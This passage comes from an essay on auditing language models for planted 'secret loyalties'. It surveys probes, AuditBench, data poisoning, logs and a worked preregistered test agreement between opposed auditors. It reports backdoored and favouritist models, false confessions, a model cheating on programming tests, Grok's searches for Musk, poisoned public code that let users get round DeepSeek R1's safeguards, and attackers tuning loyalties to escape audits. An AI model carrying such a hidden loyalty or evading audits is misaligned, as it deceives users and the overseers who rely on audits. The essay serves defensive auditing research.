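Auditors also need results from an unmodified model. Under the same leading prompts, the smallest Qwen model looked loyal in 70% of audits before its training and 40% after it. There were only 20 audits of each version, so the difference may be partly luck. An auditor who saw only the 40% would have taken it as proof of a hidden loyalty. That conclusion would have been correct, but the 40% didn't support it, because the model had looked loyal more often before the training.

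Changing the name in the prompts helped more. When Lamerton and Roger gave the auditor both the activation condition and the principal, one set of black-box techniques elicited the middle-sized model's loyalty in 18% of attempts. When they substituted four other politicians for the principal, the rate was between 4% and 8%.

Somebody also has to decide what counts as loyal behaviour. Lamerton and Roger used another AI model as a judge and checked 50 of its decisions by hand. The judge agreed with the human label in 45 cases, and in the other five it reported loyalty where the human found none. Three of those five errors were among ten conversations in which the judge reported favouritism towards the wrong politician. Errors in the same direction do not cancel out in a larger sample, so the company's auditor would have good reason to insist on a human check of every case the judge flags. The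 judge also refused to score some material, which affected nearly 5% of conversations.

Passing a black-box audit is weak evidence that a model has no hidden loyalty, because such audits seldom found the loyalty when one had been planted. A matched control can show that a model favours someone in the situations tested, but not that it would behave the same way in situations nobody thought to test.

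### Favouritism in models that people use

Researchers have run similar comparisons on deployed models, mostly testing for loyalty to the models' own makers. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) measured whether models go easier on controversies involving the company that built them than on controversies elsewhere. xAI's Grok 4.20 was the most partial, scoring 0.18 on the paper's scale, followed by DeepSeek V3.2 at 0.13. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.04 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.03, both small but statistically distinguishable from zero. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.02, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

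In *Value Leakage* (2026), researchers showed models a social media post about artificial general intelligence (AGI) and asked them to estimate the probability that language models would lead to AGI. The post was sometimes tagged with an AI company's name. GPT-5.5's estimate did not change when the tag was OpenAI. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave an estimate about 3.9% lower when the tag was Google, so any bias was against its maker.

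GPT-5.5 showed slight partiality on one task and none on the other, so two auditors would have to agree on which decisions matter before they could agree on whether the model was partial.

Even consistent partiality towards a maker has an innocent explanation. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports experiments in which researchers told models that they were a different company's model. When told it was ChatGPT, GPT-4o rated a job candidate who praised GPT above one who praised Gemini, by 5.17 to 4.98. When told it was Gemini, it rated the candidate who praised Gemini higher, by 5.12 to 5.05. In 20 of 24 such tests, models favoured the company that matched the identity they had been given.

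This suggests a simple control for any suspected loyalty to a model's maker. If the favouritism shifts when the auditor changes the model's supposed identity, a planted loyalty to the original company is a poor explanation. Grok 4's instructions included a line naming xAI as its maker. An auditor with access to the model could have replaced xAI with another company's name and checked whether the searches for Musk stopped. If they continued, the innocent explanation would have been weaker but still possible, because a model can also learn about its maker in training.

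Favouritism can also come from what a model reads while answering. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d'Elon Musk* (2026) describes a study of Grok by the company Convovo and Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, covering nearly 500 American races. Grok recommended the Republican in 92% of them, drawing partly on conservative sources. Without web access, it declined to choose in 27 of 30 cases. Its preference for Republicans therefore seems to depend heavily on its searches. But the comparison does not show why the searches returned those sources, or whether anyone arranged for them to do so.

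### What the model admits

A model can confess to a loyalty it doesn't have, even though a confession seems like the most direct evidence. Language models tend to go along with leading questions, and an auditor who asks "When do you help the chief executive?" has already suggested that the model does. In Lamerton and Roger's black-box audits, the automated judge flagged 106 responses as revealing the loyalty, but the researchers confirmed only 71 when they read them.

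In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) found that a white-box method can also produce false confessions. They adjusted models' internal activity in a direction associated with honesty, which should have made any admission more trustworthy, but the models often falsely admitted to misbehaviour. The AI agent conducting the audit then wasted time on false leads.

A model's denial is poor evidence about whether it has a hidden loyalty, because a model without one would also deny it. Sheshadri and colleagues built their models to rarely confess, on the reasonable assumption that a model with something to hide might not volunteer it.

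An admission is stronger evidence if it contains details that the auditor did not supply. Lamerton and Roger had their judge count a response only if it named the right politician, the right activation condition and the right behaviour. This rule works when researchers have planted the loyalty themselves and know those details. Nobody knows them in a real audit, so the auditors would have to treat the details as a prediction and test them. If the admission is that the model favours Norvane on orders from public hospitals, they can write 200 such orders, swap the names in half of them and count how often the model favours Norvane.

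Clues that fall short of a confession can be useful in the same way. One model that Sheshadri and colleagues built gave only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. The auditing agent rarely noticed this in ordinary conversation. But when it had the model write the *user's* side, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different AI companies and found the favouritism. With help in generating such conversations, it identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts on two versions of the model. The invented users alone would have proved little, since a model may write about Anthropic for many reasons.

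The reasoning that Grok 4 displayed was a good clue of this kind because nobody had asked about Musk. It showed what the model was searching for, but not why training had produced a model that searched for it, and the model may have no information about that.

### Internal representations

With white-box access, an auditor can look for signs of loyalty without relying on what the model says. The usual tool is a *probe*, a simple classifier that learns to tell two kinds of internal activity apart. *LoyalLens*, a small 2026 research-sprint project by 2vane, applies probes directly to hidden loyalties. It compares a model loyal to a fictional principal with a control model trained on the same material, except for about 120 tokens (words or parts of words) in the answers.

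The probe distinguished the two models perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.00, even on prompts unrelated to the principal. AUROC is the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing would give 0.5.

2vane argues that the two models differ only in the loyalty, so the loyalty must cause the internal difference between them. This is a sound answer, for this pair, to the objection that any two models with different training will differ somewhere inside. But the method is hard to use in an audit, because nobody can give auditors a copy of the suspect model that is identical except for the loyalty. A probe that detected loyalty to one principal also did not work for another, so auditors would need a new pair of models for each principal they suspect.

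This project also tried to separate liking a principal from acting for its benefit. Suppose a model prefers Norvane by the same small margin whether Norvane stands to gain £1,000 or £1 million. The model likes Norvane, but Norvane's interests do not seem to guide its choices. If the preference grows with the stakes, those interests probably do guide them. In two families of small models, the project's loyal models showed only the fixed preference. They could still count as loyal under the definition in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, because their outputs favour the principal without disclosing it. But a fixed preference is a much smaller threat than a model that looks for ways to help, and auditors could reasonably set different criteria for each.

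Without such a controlled pair, a probe may detect something other than loyalty. A model trained on the news will have a detailed internal representation of a famous chief executive, and a probe might respond to the fame. It might also respond to the text the model is reading. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* tested probes for biased answers, flattery and deliberate underperformance. When researchers removed the passages that revealed the behaviour, such as instructions or written reasoning, AUROC fell by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting. LoyalLens avoids this problem because both of its models read identical prompts, but an auditor with only one model would have to check for it.

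Internal evidence is most useful when auditors have already observed favouritism and need to choose between explanations for it. It is weak evidence of intent, because a bias that nobody planned also has to be represented somewhere in the model.

### Audits with a known answer

The best way to test these methods is to try them on models whose secret someone else already knows. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran an early test of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue whatever its training process would score highly, even when users would not want it. They then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with the model, without telling them the objective. Three teams could examine the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model and did not find it.

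The result seems to favour white-box access, but it comes from only four teams and one model. The successful teams also had the training data, so their success does not show how much access to the model's internals helped. The objective also had no principal, and auditors have fewer chances to notice a loyalty that appears only when one person's interests are at stake.

AuditBench is a larger test, with 56 models that each have one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some, such as flattery, show in almost every conversation. Others are closer to a hidden loyalty, including a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, so they could repeat each audit 16 times. The agent could always chat with the model, and in most runs it had one additional tool. At the end it made ten guesses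 and succeeded if any was right.

| Additional tool | Access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue plain text, with a second AI writing varied prompts | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with the same help | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Supplying the start of the model's answers, with the same help | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Any of these three techniques without the help | Black-box | 34.5–35.0% |
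| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing tool | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Adjusting internal activity towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

*Success rates from Sheshadri and colleagues, averaged over all the models.*

The black-box tools did best, contrary to what the earlier game suggests. White-box tools helped with one of the benchmark's four groups of models, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, but made little difference in another and slightly reduced success in the other two. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) also reports mixed results from tests in which an AI auditor had to guess a secret that a model had learned to keep, such as the user's gender. White-box methods worked best in one of the three settings.

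These results do not show that a model's internals contain little useful evidence. Sheshadri and colleagues found that an agent could fail to use the right evidence even when a tool surfaced it. In one case, the model's hidden behaviour was cheating on programming tests. An internal analysis pointed to the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating. A human expert, or a more capable agent than Haiku 4.5, might have made the connection. The researchers expect that how a tool is packaged may matter less as agents improve.

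The 58% is an average over very different behaviours, so auditors should not read it as the chance of catching a hidden loyalty. The average across tools ranged from 22.2% for the hardest group of models to 51.3% for the easiest. More importantly, every model in the benchmark had a behaviour to find. An agent that accused every model of ten common faults would sometimes be right, and it would never be penalised for accusing an innocent model because the benchmark included none. The benchmark therefore does not measure how often the same agent would raise a false alarm.

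A hidden loyalty can be easier to find when auditors have a hint about what to look for. In *Who's the Evil Twin?* (2025), one team secretly altered one of two models and another team had to identify it. With language models, the effective methods needed some hint about the undesired behaviour. An accusation of loyalty to a named person gives opposed auditors such a hint, so it is a better starting point than a general search for misbehaviour.

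### Training data

Training data can show where a behaviour came from, which conversations with the finished model cannot. Lamerton and Roger had an AI model read 100 randomly chosen conversations from each of three training sets, which contained different amounts of planted material, and rate how concerning each conversation was from 1 to 5. In the set with the most planted material, seven conversations got the top rating, and five of those were planted. In the set with the next most, three of the five top-rated conversations were planted, and in the set with the least, one of three. The researchers point out that a single flagged conversation is enough to start an investigation. There are too few cases for the exact proportions to mean much.

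Suspicious training data can have an innocent explanation. For example, a large contractor issues many press releases, and websites copy them. If an auditor finds thousands of pages praising the contractor, they may just be the result of marketing, and a model trained on them may favour the contractor without anyone at the AI company knowing. Thousands of conversations written for training, in which an assistant recommends the contractor despite a worse bid, would be harder to explain. Even then, the auditors would need to know who wrote them and why, since researchers also write examples of bad behaviour to study it.

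Finding nothing suspicious in the training data is weak evidence that a model has no hidden loyalty, because a sample can easily miss a small amount of planted material. Banerjee and Aarne cite research in which 250 malicious documents were enough to affect models of quite different sizes. If 250 were scattered among 10 million documents, an auditor who read 1,000 at random would have about a 2.5% chance of seeing even one. An automated monitor could read all the data, but Lamerton and Roger warn that a sophisticated attacker might prepare data that looks harmless to the monitor.

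### Records of who changed what

Records are the most direct evidence of intent. Banerjee and Aarne recommend logs that nobody can alter, controls on who can reach the training systems, and auditable records of what data a company used and where it came from. With these, auditors could trace a suspicious set of conversations to the account that added it, and see when it was added and whether anyone approved it. A message asking for a model that promotes the contractor without telling customers would be better evidence of intent than any number of transcripts.

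The public record on Grok shows how much such documents can establish. In *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported on 8 July 2025 that xAI had changed Grok's instructions so that it would assume some information from the media was biased. A week later, xAI added a line requiring answers to come from independent analysis, not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. Willison recorded this addition and linked to the published changes, so anyone can compare the wording before and after. The earlier wording that Willison saw did not instruct the model to consult Musk.

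But these records cover only the instructions, not what happened in training or what people at xAI said to one another. They may not cover all the instructions either, because the 2026 election study found additional instructions hidden from users in some Grok requests, according to Begeek. Hidden instructions can have an ordinary purpose, such as telling a model the date. Still, two auditors who want to rely on a company's records would need a way to confirm that the records are complete.

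A complete log can also mislead. It identifies an account, not necessarily the person using it. Banerjee and Aarne describe an imaginary attack in which foreign agents use credentials stolen from engineers at an AI company, and the log would point to the engineers. An entry may also record a real change that someone made without intending to create a loyalty. For example, an engineer might add a large collection of business news to the training data to improve the model's knowledge of companies, and accidentally make the model favour the contractor.

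Sometimes the person responsible never touches the company's systems. Banerjee and Aarne report that a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories. The text ended up in the training data of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 and let users get around its safeguards. The researcher had planned this, but DeepSeek's own logs would probably have shown only the routine collection of public code. If the government's auditor proved that someone had planted a loyalty in the same way, the company's auditor could accept the proof and still maintain that the company was a victim.

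## What would criteria agreed by opposed auditors contain, and how would each result be read?

The agreement in this section is a made-up example. Auditor S works for a government that wants a model to help its agencies choose between freight bids. S suspects that the model is secretly loyal to the chief executive of the company that built it, who also owns Norvane, one of the bidders. Auditor D works for the company that built the model and doubts the accusation. Before either runs a test, they have to agree on what to count, how many trials to run, and what each will say publicly afterwards.

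S and D can borrow the general form of their plan from *PREP-Eval*, in which Carro, Burnell and colleagues describe a step-by-step protocol for preregistering AI evaluations. The plan can be public, private or held by a trusted third party, and it could serve as the requirements in an evaluation contract. There is less guidance on the hardest parts. S and D need to test how a model tends to behave, as opposed to what it can do, and to interpret the results, but NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a best-practice guide from a network of nine countries and the European Union, covers neither.

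### The claim, the names and the controls

> *Clause 1, the claim.* When a public agency asks the model to choose between freight bids, the model recommends a weaker bid more often if the bid carries a listed company's name than if it carries a comparable company's name.

This is much narrower than "the model is loyal to the chief executive" because it covers only freight bids and leaves out intent, which S would have to look for in the company's records. NAAIMES recommends defining precisely what a test measures, partly because such a definition limits what anyone can claim from the results.

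The auditors attach every request to the agreement, because the mix of requests can hide a loyalty. Suppose the model recommends weaker bids by mistake 4% of the time, but recommends Norvane's weaker bid 64% of the time when the cargo is military. If one request in ten involves military cargo, the overall rate for Norvane is 10%. If only one in fifty does, the rate is 5.2%, which is hard to tell from 4%. S suspects some circumstances matter, so S should choose which ones the requests cover, and D should check that the weaker bid in each request really is weaker.

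> *Clause 2, the names.* S lists 30 companies and D lists 20. Neither may add a name after signing.

S lists Norvane and other companies whose success would benefit someone able to tamper with the model. D adds names that S did not want to include, such as a carrier partly owned by S's own government, so that the results could embarrass either side.

> *Clause 3, the controls.* For each listed company, S and D each propose three comparable companies, then strike out one of the other's. The remaining four share the control requests equally.

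A comparable company is about as large and well known as the listed one, since otherwise the model may simply prefer the more familiar name. The strikes guard against either side rigging the comparison. D could pick controls that the model likes, which would hide any favouritism towards Norvane, and S could pick controls that the model dislikes. Four controls are also safer than one, because the favouritism that Lamerton and Roger measured in one of their models varied widely with the alternative politician they tried.

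### How large an effect, and how many conversations

> *Clause 4, the smallest effect that matters.* Six percentage points, for example 10% for a listed company against 4% for its controls.

S would have preferred one point and D ten, but the number should depend on what the buyer can tolerate. If Norvane submits the weaker bid for 500 contracts a year, six points means about 30 contracts that should have gone to another bidder.

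The auditors have to choose the margin before they see results. A reviewer of *PRISM* (2026), a study of ways to steer models that use software tools, suggested a margin of seven points after the main results were in. All five comparisons fell within it, but the paper labels the finding exploratory because nobody had shown independently that a seven-point difference was too small to matter. D would face the same objection if D proposed a margin that the model had already met.

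The smallest effect determines how many conversations the test needs. Two kinds of error matter here. The test might find favouring that is only luck, and the auditors limit that risk to 5%. It might also miss real favouring. The chance of detecting an effect that exists is the test's *power*, and 80% is a common target. For rates of 10% and 4%, the number of conversations in each arm, meaning with the listed name and with the controls, is

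$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2 \times 0.07 \times 0.93} + 0.84\sqrt{0.10 \times 0.90 + 0.04 \times 0.96}\right)^2}{0.06^2} \approx 283.$$

The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit on false alarms in either direction, the 0.84 comes from the 80% power, and the 0.07 is the average of the two rates. If S insisted on detecting a difference of one percentage point, 5% against 4%, each arm would need 6,745 conversations.

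The formula treats the two arms as unrelated, although S and D plan to use the same requests in both and change only the name. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) shows how such pairing can reduce the number of test questions needed to show that a compressed model, a smaller and cheaper version of an original, performs as well as the original. The number depends on how often the two models disagree on individual questions, and pairing typically cut it to about a quarter. The reduction for S and D likewise depends on how often the model's results differ between the two names. If the model recommends the weaker bid under both names in 3% of requests, 172 pairs are enough, but if its mistakes under one name are unrelated to its mistakes under the other, pairing doesn't reduce the number needed. The auditors don't know which is true, so they keep the larger figure.

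Testing 50 names causes a bigger problem. If the model has no hidden loyalties and each independent test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance that all 50 come out clean is 0.95^50, or about 8%. S would find at least one loyalty that does not exist about 92% of the time.

The simplest remedy, the *Bonferroni correction*, divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each name then has to pass at 0.1%, so 1.96 in the formula becomes 3.29 and each arm needs about 616 conversations. *IatroBench* (2026), a preregistered benchmark of what models leave out of medical advice, uses a refinement called Holm–Bonferroni. The strongest result still has to pass at 0.1%, but the threshold gets slightly easier with each result after that. This can let more names pass, but only if at least one would already pass under the simple Bonferroni correction.

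| What S wants to test | Tests | Conversations per arm | Conversations in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norvane, in one set of circumstances | 1 | 283 | 566 |
| 50 companies, in one set of circumstances | 50 | 616 | 61,600 |
| 50 companies, each in ten sets of circumstances | 500 | 808 | 808,000 |

The total grows very fast, even though the number per arm grows slowly. Lamerton and Roger suggest searching in this way through every combination of candidate principal and activation condition, but warn that the computing cost becomes prohibitive for even a moderately broad search. Their audits were long conversations run by another AI system. Short purchasing requests are much cheaper, and at an assumed five cents each, those in the last row would cost about $40,000. With either kind of test, S saves a great deal by making a specific accusation.

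Testing the 50 companies in two stages would take about half as many conversations as the single large test. The first stage uses 283 conversations per arm, and the second uses fresh requests to retest any company that the model seems to favour. Cogitate similarly developed its analysis on one part of its data and tested it on the rest. A model that favours no company has only about a 3% chance of appearing to favour the same one twice. However, both stages must also detect real favouring, and the chance of that is 64%. S prefers the single large test.

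> *Clause 5, the sample.* For each listed company, the neutral team runs 616 requests with the company's name and the same 616 with the names of its controls, then stops.

### Scoring, changes and failed runs

> *Clause 6, the set-up.* The agreement fixes the model version, the exact wording of every request, the settings and the scoring program. Codes replace company names before anyone scores an answer. A refusal counts as recommending no company.

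Small choices about set-up can decide the result. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) tested in 2,430 ways whether a number mentioned beforehand pulls a model's estimates towards it, varying the model, the instructions, the treatment of outliers and other choices. Depending on the version, the models showed the bias, no bias or the opposite bias. A researcher could have reported several versions that agreed as proof of a robust effect. Scoring can matter as much as set-up. Singh changed only the rule for extracting final answers from the same responses by one model to a set of mathematics problems, and the model's score rose from 23% to 57%.

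Vaccaro also wants researchers to disclose their pilot tests, since someone who tried fifteen wordings may have kept the one that gave the expected result. S and D could go further and sign criteria for a model that does not exist yet. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes a protocol that was registered on 25 March 2026 and then run on six models released later, so the prompts could not have been tuned to those models.

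Blind scoring protects both sides from a biased scorer. Suppose the scorer misses one in ten cases of favouring and wrongly reports it in 3% of other answers. True rates of 10% and 4% then appear as 11.7% and 6.5%. The gap shrinks from 6 points to 5.2, but these mistakes cannot create a gap between equal rates, because they affect both arms alike. That protection can fail if the scorer recognises Norvane. The codes may not hide its identity if an answer mentions, say, the carrier's blue lorries, so someone has to remove such clues too.

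Another AI model will probably do most of the scoring. NAAIMES recommends checking automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample. The scoring model should also come from a company with no stake in the result. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), a model from a different vendor reviewed each report, with instructions to rerun the analysis and check every sentence against the raw records. According to the paper, this review still leaves mistakes that look right to a language model, which is a good reason to keep people involved.

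> *Clause 7, changes.* Both auditors must sign any change before the neutral team runs the step it affects. Once anyone has seen the scores broken down by company, new analyses are exploratory and cannot alter the result.

Carro and colleagues allow evaluators to depart from their plan if they document and explain the change in the final report. That works when readers trust the evaluators' motives, but opponents need to know which analysis decides the result. The registered plan for *IatroBench* called for averaging scores by scenario and leaving out empty answers. The researchers instead analysed individual responses and gave GPT-5.2's empty answers a score of 4. They disclose that under the registered rule GPT-5.2 would have missed the criterion that the other five models met. Readers can see both results, but S and D would each quote the one they preferred, so under clause 7 the registered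 analysis decides.

Dates matter as well. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* numbers its planned changes and records what was known when each was made. It also reports that one analysis was registered a day after its result was computed, in a now-withdrawn document that claimed the registration came first. If S and D each keep a dated copy of the criteria, neither has to rely on the other's honesty about the order of events.

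> *Clause 8, void tests.* The test is void if the model version changes, if more than 5% of answers are missing, if a scorer learns which company a code stands for, or if the test fails to detect an obvious planted loyalty. The neutral team decides whether the test is void before anyone compares scores by company.

*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) shows a simple way to apply the first condition. A program checks the model's identifier after every call and aborts the run if it differs from the registered one. The last condition covers a test that would have found nothing in any model. The timing keeps either side from discovering a fault only after losing. Melloni and colleagues took a similar precaution in Cogitate. People outside the laboratories that collected the data did the quality checks, using measures unrelated to the theories'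 predictions.

If nobody has seen the scores, rerunning a void test gives neither side a second chance at a lucky result, but S and D may not be able to prove that nobody looked. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026) sets out a stricter protocol for auditing AI research agents, in which every audit that starts uses up part of a fixed allowance for error, even if it never finishes. S and D could follow it by splitting their 5% between two possible runs, which would raise the number of conversations from 616 to 674 per arm. The 58 extra conversations per arm seem worthwhile, because S and D would no longer need to settle whether anyone had looked.

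### What each auditor has promised to say

> *Clause 9, results.* Each auditor publishes the statement in the table that matches the result, in full and within a week.

| Result | When it applies | S will say | D will say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | At least one company's gap passes the threshold for 50 tests and could be six points or more | "The model favours this company in freight bids. We have not shown that anyone intended it." | "The model favours this company in freight bids. We withdraw our claim that it treats bidders alike." |
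| Challenged | Every company's gap is below six points, each with 95% confidence | "We withdraw our claim that the model favours any of these 50 companies by six points or more in these requests." | "The model passed this test. That does not prove that it has no hidden loyalty." |
| Inconclusive | Any other valid result | "The test did not settle the question. We will not cite it as a sign of loyalty." | "The test did not settle the question. We will not cite it as a pass." |
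| Void | A condition in clause 8 applies | "The test failed for this reason, and we draw no conclusion about the model." | The same |

*Located but Not Releasable* (2026) describes a precedent in which experimenters wrote a claim for each possible outcome and archived the claims with the criteria before taking any measurements. When a result missed its threshold, they had to use the claim written for failure and could not lower the threshold. Those claims bound a single research team, whereas S and D each write their own and then bargain over them, which shows what each is prepared to give up.

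Suppose the model recommends the weaker bid in 25 of the 616 control requests for Norvane. Then 54 or more such recommendations under Norvane's name would support the claim, 48 or fewer would rule out a six-point preference for Norvane, and 49 to 53 would be inconclusive. The auditors can work out all such cut-offs before the test, so that nobody has to interpret a percentage under pressure.

"Challenged" requires more than a failure to find favouring. Suppose S and D had run only 50 conversations per arm and found four recommendations for Norvane's weaker bid against two for the controls. Luck could easily explain the difference, so the claim of favouring would fail. But the true gap could still be almost 12 points, so D could not call that a pass. D needs an *equivalence test*, which checks whether the data rule out a gap as large as the agreed margin. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations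 in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends declaring the largest gap you would call "the same", then checking that the whole range of plausible gaps lies within it. Few people who claim equivalence do this. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as its original, and none had stated a numerical margin in advance.

With 616 conversations per arm, the test is fair to both D and S. If the model recommends weaker bids 4% of the time whatever the name, all 50 companies will fall below the six-point limit more than 99% of the time. If it really favours one company by six points, that company has at most about a 5% chance of falling below the limit.

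Some gaps are real but small. Suppose the model recommends the weaker bid 25 times under a listed name and 6 times under the controls. The difference passes the threshold for 50 tests, yet the gap is almost certainly under six points. Similarly, four models scored detectably differently on the English and Korean puzzles in *NOLLI* (2026), but by no more than 4.8 points, well inside the agreed margin of 10. Larger tests produce such results more often. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) used more than 11,000 paired trials, enough for an effect far too small to matter to reach statistical significance. Under clause 9 a small gap counts towards "challenged", because the two auditors agreed that only six points or more would matter. S may still publish the size of the gap.

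An average can also hide opposite effects. Singh compared two compressed versions of one model and found an accuracy gap of only 0.58 points, although they differed on nearly 18% of the questions, with each version right on about half of those. A model might favour Norvane on military cargo and mark it down on everything else, so that the average gap would be close to zero. S and D should therefore publish how many recommendations changed in each direction when the name changed. Many changes would not overturn a "challenged" result, but they would give S a specific claim for a second agreement.

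### When the test finds nothing at all

A six-point margin is too wide for behaviour where a single case matters, such as deleting complaints about Norvane from an agency's files. S might run 300 conversations that give the model a chance to do this and find no deletions. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of that result would be 0.99^300, or about 5%, so S can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. When there are no deletions, dividing three by the number of conversations gives approximately the same upper limit.

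A rate just under 1% could still mean nearly 10,000 deletions in a million such conversations, so S may want a larger sample. But the limit applies only to the conditions S sampled, so a larger sample won't help if it leaves out the conditions that trigger the behavior. Lamerton and Roger trained one version of their mid-sized model on data with relatively little planted material. It encouraged extreme action in 61.5% of the test conversations that met its activation condition. It never did so in 100 automated audits, even though the auditing program was given both the politician and the activation condition in 20 of them. An auditor who divided three by 100 would have put the rate below 3%.

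The auditors should write such a finding as "no deletions in 300 conversations of the attached kind". D will want to shorten it to "no deletions", and the agreement should forbid that.

### Trying the test on models with a known answer

S and D still do not know how often the test would catch a real hidden loyalty, only how it behaves if their assumptions hold. To estimate how often, a neutral team can plant loyalties in some copies of a model, leave others clean, and give them all to the auditors in random order. The clean copies should receive some harmless extra training, or the auditors might tell the two groups apart by signs of training alone.

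The share of models with planted loyalties that the test flags is its *sensitivity*, and the share of clean models that it wrongly flags is its *false-positive rate*. Suppose the neutral team prepares 100 models with planted loyalties and 100 clean ones, and the test supports the claim of favouring for 40 of the first group and 5 of the second. Its sensitivity is 40% and its false-positive rate is 5%.

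The auditors designed the test to have 80% power when the principal's company is on the list, the requests include the right circumstances and the favouring reaches six points. If half the planted loyalties meet these conditions, the test will catch about 80% of that half, or about 40% of the total.

The 5% also doesn't follow from the correction for 50 names, which guards only against chance results. A clean model may have learned to favour Norvane from Norvane's press releases, and the test will correctly detect that preference every time. D should therefore supply some of the clean models, choosing ones that the test is likely to flag. S should supply some of the planted loyalties and make them hard to find. Each has a reason to look for difficult cases that the other would rather leave out.

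Auditors can interpret a positive result more precisely when they test more models. With 20 of each kind, flagging 8 planted models and 1 clean one gives the same 40% and 5%, but a positive result could then be anything from barely informative to about 58 times as likely from a loyal model as from a clean one. With 100 of each, the range is about 3 to 19. The uncertainty comes mainly from the small number of false alarms, so adding clean models narrows the range more than adding planted ones.

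The main weakness of this exercise is that real loyalties may differ from planted ones. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in AuditBench in two ways, by training models either on documents describing it or on example conversations. Their best auditing tool succeeded about 85% of the time on the models trained on documents. Its overall average was 58%, so it must have succeeded only about 31% of the time on the models trained on conversations. A neutral team that planted loyalties only through documents would badly overrate the tool. A capable attacker could also test versions of a loyalty against known auditing methods and keep one that escaped them.

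S and D can limit this problem by reporting sensitivity separately for each way of planting a loyalty, but they cannot remove it. If the sensitivity for real loyalties were 10%, a clean result would be almost worthless as evidence that a model has no hidden loyalty.

### The same evidence, different conclusions

A result's *likelihood ratio* is its probability if the loyalty exists divided by its probability if the loyalty does not exist. For a positive result, this is the sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate, or 40% / 5% = 8. For a negative result, meaning any valid result other than "supported", it is 60% / 95%, or about 0.63. A ratio of 1 means the result is not evidence either way.

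To use the ratio, an auditor needs a *prior*, the probability they gave to a hidden loyalty before the test. S thinks the chief executive had the motive and the access, and starts at 30%. D knows of no confirmed case at any similar company and starts at 1%. S's 30% equals odds of 3 to 7. A positive result multiplies the first number by 8, giving odds of 24 to 7, or 77%.

| | Before the test | After a positive result | After a negative result | After a negative result, if sensitivity were 90% |
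|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 30% | 77% | 21% | 4% |
| D | 1% | 7.5% | 0.6% | 0.1% |

After a positive result, S thinks the model is probably loyal and D thinks it probably is not. They agree that the result was eight times as likely from a loyal model as from one that is not, and both have updated their beliefs correctly. They still disagree because they began the test with different views about executives and companies, not about transcripts.

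A negative result from this test barely lowers S's estimate, and rightly so, because the test misses six loyal models in ten. S can still be satisfied, though D might complain otherwise. As the last column shows, if the test caught nine loyal models in ten, a negative result would lower S's estimate from 30% to about 4%. D can therefore gain more by paying for a more sensitive test than by arguing about this one's result.

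The calibration can also give a value to an "inconclusive" result. Suppose 15 of the other 60 planted models gave "inconclusive" results and 45 gave "challenged" ones, while 10 of the other 95 clean models gave "inconclusive" results and 85 gave "challenged" ones.

| Result | Planted models | Clean models | Likelihood ratio | S moves from 30% to | D moves from 1% to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 40 of 100 | 5 of 100 | 8 | 77% | 7.5% |
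| Inconclusive | 15 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 1.5 | 39% | 1.5% |
| Challenged | 45 of 100 | 85 of 100 | 0.53 | 18% | 0.5% |

On these numbers, an inconclusive result is weak evidence for S, because a loyal model produces one slightly more often. The ratio of 1.5 could easily be luck, since there are so few inconclusive results. This supports the promise in clause 9 that neither side will cite an inconclusive result.

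The auditors also need a rule for combining mixed results from different tests, which the consciousness researchers lacked. If two tests can go wrong only for unrelated reasons, the auditors can multiply their ratios. Suppose the bidding test is positive, with a ratio of 8, and a search of the training data finds nothing. Such searches often miss planted material, so the empty result has a ratio of 0.9 and hardly weakens the case. The combined ratio is 7.2, which takes S to about 76%.

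Multiplying would be wrong if D repeated the bidding test ten times, because the test would miss a loyalty to a company not on the list every time. If the list and the requests miss half of all loyalties, endless clean repetitions cannot bring S below about 18%, but adding new names and new circumstances could.

The likelihood ratio can also hide a disagreement about sensitivity. S may accept the arithmetic but believe that a real attacker would hide a loyalty better than the neutral team did. If S puts the sensitivity for real loyalties at 10%, the ratios become 2 and 0.95. A positive result then raises S's probability of a hidden loyalty to only 46%, and a negative one leaves it at 29%. Before the test, the auditors have to write down the sensitivity that each accepts. If S calls the planted loyalties too easy to detect only after a negative result, S is doing what the consciousness theorists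 did when they questioned their instruments. The lower sensitivity that S assumes also makes a positive result weaker evidence.

### From the evidence to a decision

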